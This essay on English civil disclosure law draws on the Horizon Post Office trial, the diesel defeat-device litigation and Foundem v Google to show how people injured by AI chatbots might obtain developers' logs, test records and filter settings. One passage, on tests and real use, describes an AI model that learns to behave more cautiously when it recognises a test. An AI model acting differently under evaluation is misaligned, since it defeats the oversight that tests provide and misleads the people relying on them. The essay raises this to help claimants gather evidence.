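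Neither set of records was complete or neutral. Engineers did not always create an entry for a known error, and they sometimes closed a PEAK as user error after ruling that out in the same PEAK. In one 2017 incident, a customer paid £100 to top up an account. The first attempt timed out and the second went through, but Horizon charged the branch £200. The log entry described this as a possible user error, but it also contained a second-by-second record of the transaction, from which the judge concluded that the cause was a bug. A claimant should be just as cautious about an AI developer's label on an incident, such as "user misuse", and ask for the conversation itself.

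### Existence, relevance and control

The claimants asked for the Known Error Log by name in their letter of claim in April 2016. The Post Office's solicitors replied that such documents, "if they exist", were not relevant, because the claimants had not explained how Horizon was defective. The claimants needed the log to explain this. In October 2016 the solicitors accepted that the log existed but said it had nothing to do with the claim. In its formal defence, in July 2017, the Post Office added that the log was outside its control and that, as far as it knew, nothing in the log could affect a branch's accounts. At a hearing that October, the Post Office's barrister called the log "a complete red herring" and gave the example of a printer that worked only if someone kicked it.

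This description was badly wrong. The barrister was passing on what Fujitsu had told the Post Office, and the court had neither a witness statement from Fujitsu nor the contract between the two companies. He did suggest a compromise, in which the computer experts would inspect the log and the legal argument would be postponed. In its submissions of July 2019, the Post Office stressed that it had offered an inspection before the hearing and had not resisted disclosure once the log's relevance was clear. Fraser gave the Post Office credit for the compromise. He also pointed out that if the claimants had accepted Fujitsu's account of the log, the court would not have learned the extent of the bugs.

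The inspection led to the PEAKs because the log entries referred to them. The trial began on 11 March 2019. The records arrived over nearly two years.

| Date | What the claimants received | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2017 | Inspection of the log at Fujitsu's premises | A month after the first order for it |
| May 2018 | Most of the log entries used at trial | Ten months before trial |
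| 27 September 2018 | More than 218,000 PEAKs | Two weeks before the expert reports were due |
| 25 October 2018 | 3,866 more PEAKs | Two weeks after the first expert reports |
| 18 April 2019 | 2,590 records of changes to the system | During a break in the trial |
| 31 May 2019 | 18 documents, including PEAKs | One working day before the claimants' expert gave evidence |
| October 2019 | About 5,000 earlier versions of log entries | Three months after the last day of the trial |

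Mr Justice Fraser asked why so much material had arrived during the trial. The Post Office's barrister, again relying on what others had told him, said that Fujitsu had found a forgotten database at least ten years old. The next day, the claimants' barrister produced one of the newly disclosed PEAKs, dated August 2018. A Fujitsu employee had also identified an important PEAK on 29 March, and the Post Office's solicitors had held it for two months while they investigated. Fraser thought 48 to 72 hours would have been reasonable.

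The 5,000 earlier versions came to light because the claimants' solicitors asked about some other late documents. The Post Office had stated in its disclosure questionnaire, based on information from Fujitsu, that Fujitsu no longer held old versions. Fujitsu admitted on 30 September 2019 that this was wrong. The judge took no account of the new material, and his preliminary view was that he would not have reopened the trial even if the claimants had asked. AI developers may likewise overwrite system prompts, filter settings and lists of known problems between an injury and a trial. A claimant should therefore ask for the version in use on the day of the injury, and for evidence supporting any statement that it no longer exists.

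The Post Office pointed out that both sides had voluntarily adopted Model C, under which a party searches for specified documents. The judge replied that this did not excuse the Post Office from volunteering adverse documents it knew about. He also criticised the claimants, one of whom had relevant letters in a box file that his solicitors had never asked him about. But the Post Office had a much larger burden, having disclosed 517,965 documents by the end of the trial, compared with the claimants' 1,525.

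### What the experts found

Jason Coyne, the claimants' computer expert, started from individual faults. He read the log entries, followed their references to PEAKs and worked out what each problem had done to branch accounts. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, started from the system's overall reliability and read about a tenth as many of these records. He picked out 259 log entries by searching for the pound sign, but engineers writing PEAKs about missing money sometimes left the sign out or wrote "pds" instead. A search of an AI developer's messages for "self-harm" could similarly miss a serious discussion if staff used an internal code for it.

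The Post Office also relied on averages. Horizon had produced about three million sets of monthly branch accounts, and the Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money to a bug. Coyne answered that one bug had affected a single branch five times, and that it would be very unusual for lightning to strike the same person that often. The judge rejected the argument because some bugs affected only branches that did particular things, such as handling foreign currency. An AI developer may similarly argue that only one conversation in ten million goes wrong. That figure could be relevant to whether the developer took reasonable care, but it is very weak evidence of what happened in the claimant's conversation.

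The experts listed 29 possible bugs. By the end of the trial, the Post Office accepted that 21 of them existed but disputed their effects. Fraser found that 25 were bugs that could affect branch accounts, and accepted Coyne's evidence that 22 had caused lasting discrepancies. The totals depend on how one groups related faults, and he put the number at about 30 if some entries were split. The totals are also slightly inconsistent, because *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists one of the 22 as having had no impact on branch accounts.

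The judge's main conclusions don't depend on the exact count. He found that the original system, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its online successor was somewhat better, but not good enough to justify the Post Office's confidence in it. Only the version used since 2017 was far more robust. Faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. He left the question of whether a bug had caused any particular claimant's loss to later trials. The same question would matter in an AI claim, because proof that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice does not prove that it harmed the claimant.

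### Records held by a supplier or a parent company

A party has control of a document if it has a right to inspect or copy it, and the Post Office's contract gave it access to Fujitsu's records for use in court cases. The Post Office had argued that the log resembled a professional's private working papers, which a client has no right to see. In July 2019 it conceded that, on the facts it then knew, it would no longer claim the log was outside its control. The judge called the original position "verging on entirely unarguable". The Fujitsu contract was added to the trial papers only on the last day of evidence, some 20 months after the hearing at which the Post Office denied control.

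A claimant suing a business that uses another company's model should therefore start by asking for the contract between the two companies. If a clinic's contract lets it audit the safety tests of the model behind its chatbot, the clinic controls the test records and may have to disclose them, even if it has never looked at them. It made no difference that the Post Office did not use the Known Error Log. A small business on a developer's standard terms is less likely to have such a right, because it won't have negotiated access as the Post Office did. Without that right, the claimant would have to seek the test records from the developer.

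Disclosure is harder to obtain when the documents belong to another company in the same corporate group. In Lonrho v Shell (1980), the House of Lords held that parent companies did not have to produce their foreign subsidiaries' documents when they had no immediate right to them and the subsidiaries' directors would have had to agree. A subsidiary usually has even less right to its parent's documents, so an English sales company could truthfully say that the evaluation records belong to its American parent. But judges look at how the companies work in practice, following the Court of Appeal's approach in North Shore Ventures v Anstead Holdings (2012). A standing arrangement that gives one company free access to another's documents can amount to control. If engineers in London log in to the parent's test database every morning, the claimant has a good argument that the English company controls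 those records. Occasional cooperation would probably not be enough.

### What a court can do when disclosure fails

English judges have a range of powers over a party that does not disclose what it should:

- **Costs.** The judge can order the party to pay for the wasted work, whoever wins the case. For serious misconduct the judge can assess those costs on the indemnity basis, which gives the paying party the burden of showing that an item was unreasonable and removes the test of proportionality.
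- **An order with a deadline.** An "unless order" requires disclosure by a fixed date and states the penalty for missing it, which is often the loss of the party's claim or defence. The penalty takes effect automatically, and the party then has to ask the court for relief.
- **Striking out.** The judge can strike out a defence for breach of a rule or order. This is normally a last resort, for persistent disobedience or where a fair trial has become impossible.
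- **Contempt.** The penalty for a dishonest disclosure statement can be a fine or up to two years in prison. The applicant has to prove the contempt to the criminal standard.
- **Adverse inference.** The judge can conclude that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. In Royal Mail Group v Efobi (2021), which concerned absent witnesses, the Supreme Court treated this as a matter of common sense.

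A party also needs the court's permission to rely on a document it failed to disclose. This rule is little use against a developer hiding a bad test result, because the developer would not want to rely on that result.

Adverse inference is the most promising of these powers where an AI developer has lost its logs or never ran an obvious test. In Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet (2010), a seaman claimed that noise had damaged his hearing, and his employer had failed in its duty to measure the noise. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence hard to obtain risks adverse findings of fact. A claimant against an AI developer would have to show that the developer had a duty to run the test or preserve the log, and would still need some evidence to support the inference. A routine deletion before anyone complained would be a much weaker basis.

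Fraser used hardly any of these powers against the Post Office in the Horizon trial. He ordered witness statements to explain the late records and another false statement to the court, that Royal Mail had refused to hand over some audit documents. Nobody had asked Royal Mail for them, and it produced them readily when asked. He criticised the Post Office's disclosure at length and set standards for the trials due to follow, but he made no unless order, struck nothing out and drew no adverse inference about the bugs. He said he would assess the Post Office's case as if the disclosure failures had not happened. The parties settled days before he published the judgment, so he did not decide who should pay for the disruption.

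The claimants were partly responsible for the court's restraint, since they complained often but made almost no formal applications. The judge told both sides to apply or drop the complaint. Contempt would also have been hard to establish, because the Post Office said it had believed the false information it repeated from Fujitsu, and the court usually heard only that "Fujitsu" had said something, not which employee. The same problem could arise if a clinic repeats an AI developer's account of its logs. The claimant should then ask for a witness statement from a named person at the developer, and apply for a disclosure order against the developer if none arrives.

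Lawyers who mishandle disclosure can also face professional discipline, though that may be slow. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reported in October, nearly seven years after the judgment, that the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board was worried about regulators' powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

### The presumption that computers work properly

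English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, which was another difficulty for people the Post Office prosecuted. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, describes this as a rebuttable presumption of the common law, meaning that judges developed it and contrary evidence can displace it. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), published by the technology law society SCL, traces the present position to the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, which repealed that requirement. In a Horizon prosecution, the evidence needed to rebut the presumption was in Fujitsu's logs.

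The Civil Evidence Act 1995 removed the civil courts' special conditions for computer records. A civil judge may assume that an ordinary machine worked unless someone gives a reason to doubt it, but the claimant still has to prove its case. Once the Bates claimants had the logs and an expert, the judge decided Horizon's reliability on the evidence.

The proposed reform concerns criminal cases. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), ran from 21 January to April 2025. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called reform urgent and argued that the Law Commission, which reviews English law, reached the wrong conclusions when it recommended the change. The government does not appear to have changed the presumption by early December 2026.

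The presumption that a computer was working properly fits AI systems badly. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both the 1984 rule and its replacement are outdated, because courts now receive the uncertain outputs of probabilistic models as well as stored records. A chatbot can also run exactly as built and still give dangerous advice. In an injury claim, the presumption might help establish that a log shows the right time and model version, but it should not help a developer prove that the chatbot's answer was safe. The European Union's new product liability rules contain a presumption against defendants who withhold evidence, and English law has no equivalent.

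### Did disclosure work?

Disclosure arguably worked in the Horizon case. The claimants asked for an error log that the Post Office would not admit existed, and two years later their expert had most of it. The log led him to more than 200,000 further records, which led the Post Office to accept 21 bugs after years of insisting that Horizon was reliable. Engineers had written these records for each other long before the trial, and the judge found them more revealing than much of what Fujitsu's witnesses said in court. In February 2006, for example, the Fujitsu engineer Anne Chambers wrote that one bug had "been around for years".

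Ten months after writing that, Chambers gave evidence for the Post Office against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster it was suing over a shortfall. Castleton had no lawyer at the trial. According to the *Claimant's Skeleton Argument* (2026), a written outline of his current case, he had neither the Known Error Log nor any expert evidence, and the Post Office won in January 2007. Chambers told a public inquiry in 2023 that her manager had instructed her not to disclose the log. Castleton now argues that the Post Office obtained the judgment by fraud. By his account, the Post Office accepts that the judgment was wrong and would agree to set it aside, but does not accept that there was fraud and says the 2019 settlement bars his claim.

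The rules were not very different in 2006, when standard disclosure already covered documents that damaged a party's own case. The Post Office probably also had a right to the log. The version history of its Fujitsu contract began in August 2006, four months before Castleton's trial, and Fraser thought the clause on access to records had probably been in the contract throughout. But Castleton lacked the means to use the rules. He needed to know that the log existed, and he needed an expert who could read it and lawyers who could keep asking after the first refusal.

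By June 2019 the claimants' costs had reached £12.6 million, or about £22,700 for each of the 555, compared with an average shortfall of about £33,700. Sharing the costs only just made the case possible, and it would have made no sense for one person to spend £12.6 million contesting a single shortfall. The Post Office eventually paid £57.75 million to settle, and legal and funding costs took most of it.

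Even the well-funded claimants did not get everything. A barrister had warned the Post Office in 2013 that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence in its prosecutions had not revealed bugs he knew about. According to the *Claimant's Skeleton Argument*, that advice emerged only during the criminal appeals in November 2020, nearly a year after the Bates judgment. Because it was legal advice, the Post Office could ordinarily have withheld it as privileged in the civil case. The instruction to keep the log from Castleton came out because a lawyer questioned Chambers at the inquiry. Disclosure does not include such questioning and can produce only what someone wrote down.

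Disclosure worked in Bates for a large group of claimants who had a funder, a persistent expert and the name of the document they wanted. Someone injured by a chatbot may have a claim worth no more than a single Horizon shortfall, and may not know what the developer calls its error log.

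## The diesel emissions claims and hidden control software

The English diesel emissions claims concern software that allegedly made cars cleaner in an official test than on the road. An AI model can likewise behave well in its developer's tests and badly with a customer, so these claims give some idea of how an English court would handle evidence of such a gap. About 1.6 million claims are under way against 16 manufacturers, according to a ruling by one of the judges managing the litigation (Constable, 2026, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*). Lawyers call the cases the Pan-NOx litigation, after the nitrogen oxides (NOx) in diesel exhaust.

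A diesel car had to keep its NOx emissions below a legal limit in a laboratory test before its maker could sell it. The parties agreed that the cars did not have to meet the same limit on the road, but a European regulation prohibited most "defeat devices". Broadly, a defeat device is any hardware, software or design feature that weakens a car's emissions controls in real driving, though the parties disagreed about the exact definition. An owner cannot tell from driving a car whether it has one.

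### Volkswagen's two modes

The first group case, against Volkswagen, involved more than 90,000 customers, according to the Law Society Gazette. *The VW NOx Emissions Group Litigation* (Waksman, 2020) recounts that American research had already exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions. According to a later judgment on BAILII, a free database of case law, the software recognised the test and ran the engine in "Mode 1". At all other times it used "Mode 2", in which NOx emissions exceeded the limit. The modes differed in exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some exhaust back into the engine to reduce NOx. In April 2020 Mr Justice Waksman ruled that the software was an unlawful defeat device, and Volkswagen later settled.

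Two separate modes are about the clearest evidence a claimant could have that a car behaves differently under test. Peugeot-Citroën denied using any such modes, and much of its dispute with the claimants concerned "thermal windows", software that reduces emissions control when the air is colder or hotter than a set range. The maker can say that this protects the engine, and the claimant can reply that the range includes the temperatures at which official tests take place. Deciding between those explanations requires design records, which only the maker has.

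### Twenty vehicles for 1.6 million claims

The High Court manages the claims through 13 group litigation orders, which let it decide common issues for many claims at once. It chose five lead manufacturers (Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan) and paused the claims against the others. At trial, it examined 20 agreed "core sample vehicles". The law firm Duane Morris' *Dieselgate England a pyrrhic victory for some* (2026) explains that the result binds everyone in all 13 groups.

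Constable explains that the court wanted a broad spread of technologies and software settings so that its findings would help to resolve claims against makers outside the trial. It also wanted several lead makers in case one settled before judgment. According to Cockerill (2024), in *Thomas John Joshua & Ors v Renault SA & Ors*, shared engines were another reason to include Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. Suzuki and Mercedes, for example, had reportedly used the same Renault engine in some of their own cars, though with variations in hardware and settings.

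Sampling also limited the search for documents, because the trial needed detailed evidence on only 20 vehicles. In March 2024 the court ordered early technical disclosure to help with the sampling. According to Peugeot-Citroën, the order covered 100 categories of vehicle that the claimants would choose. For each category, the makers had to describe the relevant emissions hardware and provide all the files in the software that controlled it, including updates.

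The same method could work for AI. Suppose 5,000 people claim that a chatbot gave them dangerous advice about medicines over two years, during which the developer released nine versions. A court could first order a short description of each version, its hidden instructions, its filters and the tests it went through. The parties could then choose three versions for a full search of test results and staff messages. The developer would avoid six expensive searches, and the claimants would still get a detailed account of the versions that mattered most. Many products run on the same model, just as many cars share an engine, so the findings might also help people who used a different product, although they would not settle every question because each business adds its own instructions and filters.

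A badly chosen sample can harm people who had no say in choosing it. If the three sampled versions happened to be the safest, the sample could greatly weaken the claims of people who used the other six. The developer should therefore describe all nine versions before anyone chooses the sample.

### Explaining the software before the defence

The Peugeot-Citroën claimants said they could not set out their case properly without some early disclosure. Fontaine (2023), in *Michael Lott & Ors v PSA Automobiles SA & Ors*, records that the court had told the companies to send a substantive reply and their key documents. The companies sent 16 documents, but the claimants said these were all either already public or in the claimants' possession. The claimants wanted to know, for each model variant, which part of the emissions system any defeat device altered and which measurements triggered the change.

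The companies objected that answering would require internal and outside experts to examine the cars model by model. They also argued that the question arose only if the cars contained defeat devices, which they had denied. Senior Master Fontaine called this "unnecessarily pedantic and unhelpful" and decided that they should provide the technical details. The claimants could not instruct an expert without information that only the makers had, and without it, pleading a case about so many models would cost far more later. But she indicated that she might have refused the same request from a single claimant, which is discouraging for an individual suing an AI developer. The companies obtained permission to appeal, but the court put the appeal on hold as the wider litigation developed.

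Mr Justice Fraser, who had decided the Horizon case, dealt with a similar request against Mercedes in July 2023. Before Mercedes had served its defence, the claimants asked for papers from a South Korean competition investigation. In *Aurora Cavallari & Ors v Mercedes-Benz Group AG & Ors* (Fraser, 2023), he ordered Mercedes to disclose the regulator's full decision and the documents mentioned in it, partly to correct the "information asymmetry" between the sides. He refused the broader request for papers from the investigation file. Mercedes said the file, which ran to thousands of pages, had no index. Fraser found that hard to believe and ordered the company to create one.

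An index would be very useful to someone suing an AI developer, who may not know the names of its test databases. Fraser pointed out that a party with no index is in a weak position to complain that a request is too wide. Disclosure covers only documents that already exist, so he relied on his powers to manage group litigation. A judge hearing a single claim might be more reluctant to do the same.

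Claimants could start equally well from a regulator's investigation of an AI developer, because someone will already have collected the documents. But the regulator's conclusions might not count as evidence. In the diesel emissions claims, the English court could not treat the South Korean regulator's findings as proof, so the claimants had to prove the facts themselves.

By July 2025 the formal pleadings contained much more technical detail, including the measurements that governed the emissions controls and the values at which those controls changed, according to Mondaq's *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings*. The makers had kept much of this in confidentiality rings, but the judge lifted the redactions. Mercedes had earlier fought to keep a set of its documents confidential, but the court held that all but one contained nothing confidential, according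 to the High Court's *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG & Ors*. An AI developer that pleads that its safety filter "worked normally" should similarly have to explain which filter it means, what it was checking for and what score would have blocked the answer. The developer would have a better argument for secrecy than the makers of ten-year-old cars if it still used the same filter and an attacker could exploit the details.

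### The French blocking statute

Renault and Peugeot-Citroën also objected that French law made disclosure a crime. The French blocking statute prohibits anyone from seeking or handing over commercial or technical documents as evidence for foreign proceedings, unless a treaty allows it. An individual risks six months in prison or a fine of €18,000, and a company risks a fine of €90,000. The makers asked instead to send the documents through a commissioner appointed under the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad. Both sides agreed that this would remove the risk of prosecution.

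Under the Court of Appeal's decision in Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (2019), English judges can order disclosure even if obeying would break another country's criminal law, but they do not do so lightly. The objecting party must prove a real risk of prosecution, and a technical breach is not enough. If there is a real risk, the judge weighs it against the importance of the documents to a fair outcome. Where a treaty offers another route, the judge also considers the delay and expense of using it. The judge can then reduce the risk by restricting who sees the documents.

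Cockerill accepted that the French statute covered the documents but found no real risk of prosecution. The experts knew of only one reported conviction in more than 40 years, of a lawyer who had obtained information by deception and was fined €10,000. The makers had more recent evidence that a French government office had warned it would report any breach, and that the Paris prosecutor had summoned an in-house lawyer from each company. This did not persuade Cockerill, because the makers had themselves asked to meet the prosecutor's office, and their letters to the government office had not explained why the English orders were reasonable. They had also disclosed nothing yet, so there was nothing to prosecute. She expected French prosecutors to respect an English court's order out of comity, the regard that countries' legal systems show each other.

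Even if the risk had been real, she would have ordered direct disclosure into a confidentiality ring. The treaty route seemed manageable for one list of documents. She thought it might take about a month once the request reached the French ministry, and the proposed commissioner's earlier appointments had usually cost less than £8,000. But requests would first wait in a long queue at the High Court office that sends them abroad, and French officials might shorten the lists. Both problems would get worse as disclosure expanded.

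The comity argument is the least secure part of the ruling, since apparently nobody had asked the French law experts about it. A Californian court had also taken the opposite course in March 2024, ordering disclosure through the Hague Convention in Pitt v Jolie because of the same statute. A French AI developer that relied on the statute in England would still probably fail unless French prosecutors began bringing cases. A developer in a country that had recently jailed managers for sending files abroad would have a much stronger argument, and an English judge might then accept a slower treaty route or a shorter list of documents.

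### What the documents and the road tests proved

By 2025 the disclosed documents included the makers' own test results, design documents and communications with regulators, according to *Dieselgate High Court blocks attempts by car manufacturers to hide key documents* (2025) by Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' solicitors. A testing programme also covered sample vehicles with various versions of the software, according to the barristers' chambers One Essex Court. The trial ran from 6 October to 18 December 2025, with closing arguments in March 2026.

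The judge, by then Lady Justice Cockerill, found limits to both kinds of evidence. According to her official summary, the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a paper analysis without test data will usually not prove that a device made the emissions controls less effective. But the test results were hard to interpret, and no method of isolating the effect of one software setting on NOx was entirely satisfactory.

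She nevertheless found two prohibited devices, and Constable describes the evidence for each. The Mercedes device controlled the engine's coolant. It operated in the air temperatures, oil temperatures and atmospheric pressure of the official test, and a timer let it run for slightly longer than the test. The company's engineering expert gave no credible explanation for this, and there were few documents about it. The judge also took account of findings by the KBA, the German vehicle regulator. Mercedes had removed the device in a software update in December 2015.

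The Peugeot-Citroën device split the main injection of fuel into two. Its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, which made it harder to condemn. But the judge had a reason for suspicion because the software activated the device under conditions that matched the motorway part of the test. The device rarely worked in ordinary use, and in a road test it operated for only one second.

Both sides spent heavily on expert evidence, and some of it was poor. Mosby's *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group and Others* (2026) reports that the judge criticised three expert witnesses for failing in their duties to the court. Solicitors Journal's *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG* (2026) reports that at earlier costs hearings the court had repeatedly found it hard to justify how much work the claimants' lawyers put into expert evidence.

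### A mostly unsuccessful claim

On 10 July 2026 the judge rejected most of the allegations, including all of those against Ford. She held that a device is prohibited only if it detects some feature of the test and its purpose is to make the emissions controls work better during the test than in other driving. Proof that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. In case a higher court disagreed, she also decided which devices would be prohibited under a broader definition. The figures below come from Constable and from Brick Court Chambers' *Vorsprung durch quantum* (2026).

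| Maker | Devices alleged | Prohibited under the judge's definition | Prohibited under the broader definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The claimants proved 2 prohibited devices, and the same documents and tests would have proved 10 more under a broader interpretation of the regulation. The other 20 allegations would have failed even then, some because the device operated only outside normal driving conditions and others because the claimants had not proved that it made the emissions controls less effective.

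The judge decided that owners can sue over a breach of the emissions regulation, and the claimants want to appeal against her definition. Constable refused to postpone the damages trial against Mercedes, due to begin on 26 October 2026, but paused the proceedings against the other lead makers. Mercedes has since argued that its customers lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*. The court does not appear to have ruled on damages by early December.

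The carmakers are seeking more than £120 million towards their legal costs, and the claimants have warned that their insurance might not cover it, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*. That is about £75 for each of the 1.6 million claims.

### Tests and real use in an AI claim

An AI developer defending an injury claim will probably point to good test results. The claimant needs to know whether the tests resembled the conditions in which the harm occurred. The developer may have tested an earlier version, or tested with a strict filter that it later relaxed because customers complained. Records of versions and settings should show either change.

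It would be harder to prove that the model itself behaved differently because it recognised a test. Volkswagen's software had a function that switched modes, which an expert could find and describe. A model may learn in training to act more cautiously when a question looks like part of a test, without any engineer intending it, and there may be no line of code that shows the difference. A law that required a deliberate purpose, as the diesel definition does, would rarely apply. A claim in negligence does not require that purpose, and could succeed if the claimant proved that the developer knew, or should have known, that its tests were a poor guide to real use and released the model anyway.

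The most useful request would therefore cover both the test and the real conversation. For each, the claimant should ask for the model version, the hidden instructions, the active filters and the tools the model could use. Staff discussions about whether the model had recognised the tests would also matter, as would any monitoring results that differed from the test results. A developer could reasonably ask to limit the request to one version and one type of harm.

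An expert with those settings could test whether a filter mattered by sending the claimant's message to the model 1,000 times with the filter on and 1,000 times with it off, keeping everything else the same. If the model gave dangerous advice 4 times with the filter and 90 times without it, the filter's effect would be fairly clear. This kind of comparison was very difficult with the cars because the results of a road test also depend on the weather, the traffic and the driver.

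But the expert needs access to the version of the model that the claimant used. Anyone can buy a used diesel car and measure its exhaust without asking the manufacturer, and outside research had exposed Volkswagen before the English claims began. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can change or withdraw it at any time. An expert who questions the chatbot a year after the injury may be testing a different system, so safe answers would prove little about what it told the claimant. Models that anyone can download are more like cars, because an expert can keep a copy, but the copy will not include the instructions and filters that a business added to its product.

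A claimant's first letter should therefore ask the developer to preserve the model version and its settings as well as the logs. The developer could fairly object to keeping an old model publicly available because of one complaint, especially if it had withdrawn the model for safety reasons. Storing a copy offline would cost much less, and a judge could decide later who may test it.

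## Foundem v Google and access to secret algorithms

A company that has to disclose a secret design may still object to who reads it. In Infederation v Google, a small price-comparison firm needed an expert to explain Google's ranking algorithms. Google objected to the expert, who earned his living advising websites on how to rank higher, arguing that he could not forget what he read. An AI developer could make much the same objection to almost anyone qualified to examine its safety filters.

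Infederation, which traded as Foundem, launched its comparison site in June 2006. Its founders, Adam and Shivaun Raff, said a Google program known as Algorithm A pushed the site down the search results almost at once and kept it there until December 2009. The firm sued Google on 22 June 2012, according to the High Court's *CAT Transfer Order* (2023). Five years later the European Commission decided that Google had unlawfully favoured its own shopping service over its rivals', and fined it a little over €2.4 billion, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Ruling (Scope of Stage 1 Trial)* (2026). That finding bound the English courts, but Foundem's claim went further. For example, Foundem had to prove for itself its allegation that Google had no good reason to apply Algorithm A to its site at all.

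### The three rings

In July 2019 Google asked the court to strike out the parts of the claim that went beyond the Commission's decision, relying on statements from its solicitor and two of its software engineers. Roth (2020), in *Infederation Limited v Google LLC*, records that Google had marked 20 of the 25 exhibits as restricted when it served them. The parties had agreed on three confidentiality rings, which the court had approved.

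| Ring | Members on Foundem's side | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | The Raffs, their lawyers and their experts | Those marked "confidential" |
| Inner, called "legal eyes only" | Outside solicitors and barristers, and economic experts | 127 of the roughly 1,000 documents Google had disclosed |
| Restricted inner | 10 named outside solicitors and barristers | Included six that Google used in its application, one of them a fuller copy of another |

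The Raffs understood search technology but could not see the most secret documents. Google did not dispute that their lawyers, who could see the documents, needed an expert to understand them properly.

### The objection to the expert

Foundem chose Philipp Klöckner, a search-optimisation consultant in Berlin with more than 14 years' experience. Google let him into the outer ring a month before the hearing but refused to admit him to the other two. Its solicitor said that someone in his line of work could hardly avoid relying on the information, even unconsciously, which would give his clients an advantage over other websites and make search results less reliable. Google did not suggest that he would deliberately break a promise of secrecy. It also pointed out that he owned 4% of a German comparison service that had complained to the Commission about Google. He had advised that company on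 its complaint, but that work ended in 2016.

Google also argued that no expert needed to read these documents, because it was using them mainly to show that the Commission had already seen them and had taken no action on them. Mr Justice Roth read the main engineer's statement and disagreed, because it also explained what the algorithms were for, how they worked and how Google had applied them to Foundem. Klöckner had written that the redactions prevented him from telling whether Algorithm A targeted poor-quality sites or sites that competed with Google, which was close to the central question in the case.

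Roth accepted that Google had good reason to protect the documents, but said it must either admit Klöckner to both inner rings or stop relying on the restricted documents and on the two sections of the engineer's statement that Foundem could not fairly answer without them. If Google stopped relying on that material, it could keep the rest of its evidence but could not serve a rewritten version without the court's permission. If it admitted Klöckner, he would have to give an undertaking, a formal promise to the court that a judge can punish him for breaking. Because he lived in Germany, he would also have to accept the English court's power to enforce the undertaking.

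Roth conceded that it is difficult not to use information once you have it. He thought Klöckner would have to decide conscientiously which other work he could still do, as a German lawyer named Sedlmaier had been trusted to do in an earlier patent case, IPCom v HTC (2013). The comparison was a little generous to Foundem, because Sedlmaier was bound by a professional code and Klöckner only by his undertaking. But without Klöckner, Foundem would probably have had no expert. Its solicitors said that every other candidate they approached, including academics, had refused to act against Google, and Roth did not find this surprising. Google had suggested two people it would accept, but a party does not have to use an expert proposed by its opponent.

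An AI developer could face the same choice. If it asked a court to throw out a claim because its safety filter was working properly, and relied on a secret design document to show this, it would have to let the claimant's expert read the document or make its case without it. That choice would not help claimants see damaging documents, because the developer would gladly leave those out. But Roth also held that Foundem was entitled to look through Google's other restricted documents for anything that put its arguments in a different light, and that Klöckner reasonably needed to see them for many of his purposes.

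### Why a court will rarely exclude the party itself

A party may normally see the evidence against it. In Al Rawi v Security Service (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let the government defend a damages claim using material that neither the claimants nor their own lawyers would see. Lord Dyson recognised a limited exception for commercial secrets, since a claim brought to protect a secret would be pointless if the claimant had to reveal it to a rival. Parliament has since allowed closed evidence in civil cases involving national security. That legislation might cover a government test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but would not cover an ordinary trade secret.

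Judges in patent cases had already worked out how to apply the exception. In Roussel Uclaf v ICI (1990), Mr Justice Aldous aimed for the fullest disclosure that would still adequately protect the secret. He gave two patent attorneys employed by one of the parties access to it, on stricter undertakings. He said that a party that cannot see important evidence cannot follow much of its own case or understand its lawyers' advice. A person suing an AI developer would have this difficulty when deciding whether to accept a settlement, because her solicitor might tell her that the claim was weak because of a report she was not allowed to read.

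IPCom v HTC shows that the people most likely to be denied access to confidential documents are those involved in a party's commercial negotiations. IPCom was a very small company that licensed patents, and it wanted its own people to see the terms on which phone makers had taken licences from other licensors. Mr Justice Floyd excluded a commercial adviser and the two people who ran the company, because they would find it hard to avoid using the figures in their next negotiation. He admitted Sedlmaier, an outside lawyer who knew the business well enough to speak for it.

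In TQ Delta v Zyxel (2018), Mr Justice Henry Carr considered a confidentiality ring that would have let one party bar its opponent's staff from seeing any document it chose. He called this "wrong in principle" because the excluded party would have had to apply to court for each document it wanted. He would allow such a restriction for particular documents that were only marginally relevant and would cause damage if released, and perhaps, in exceptional cases, for more important documents before trial.

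Roth drew three principles from these cases: confidentiality rings that exclude a party are exceptional, they must be as narrow as possible, and the court must check that they cause no unfairness. He did not decide whether a judge can keep a party from seeing evidence at trial. One judge had doubted in 2012 that this power existed, but Roth noted that several patent and competition cases had ended with some evidence still restricted to lawyers and experts.

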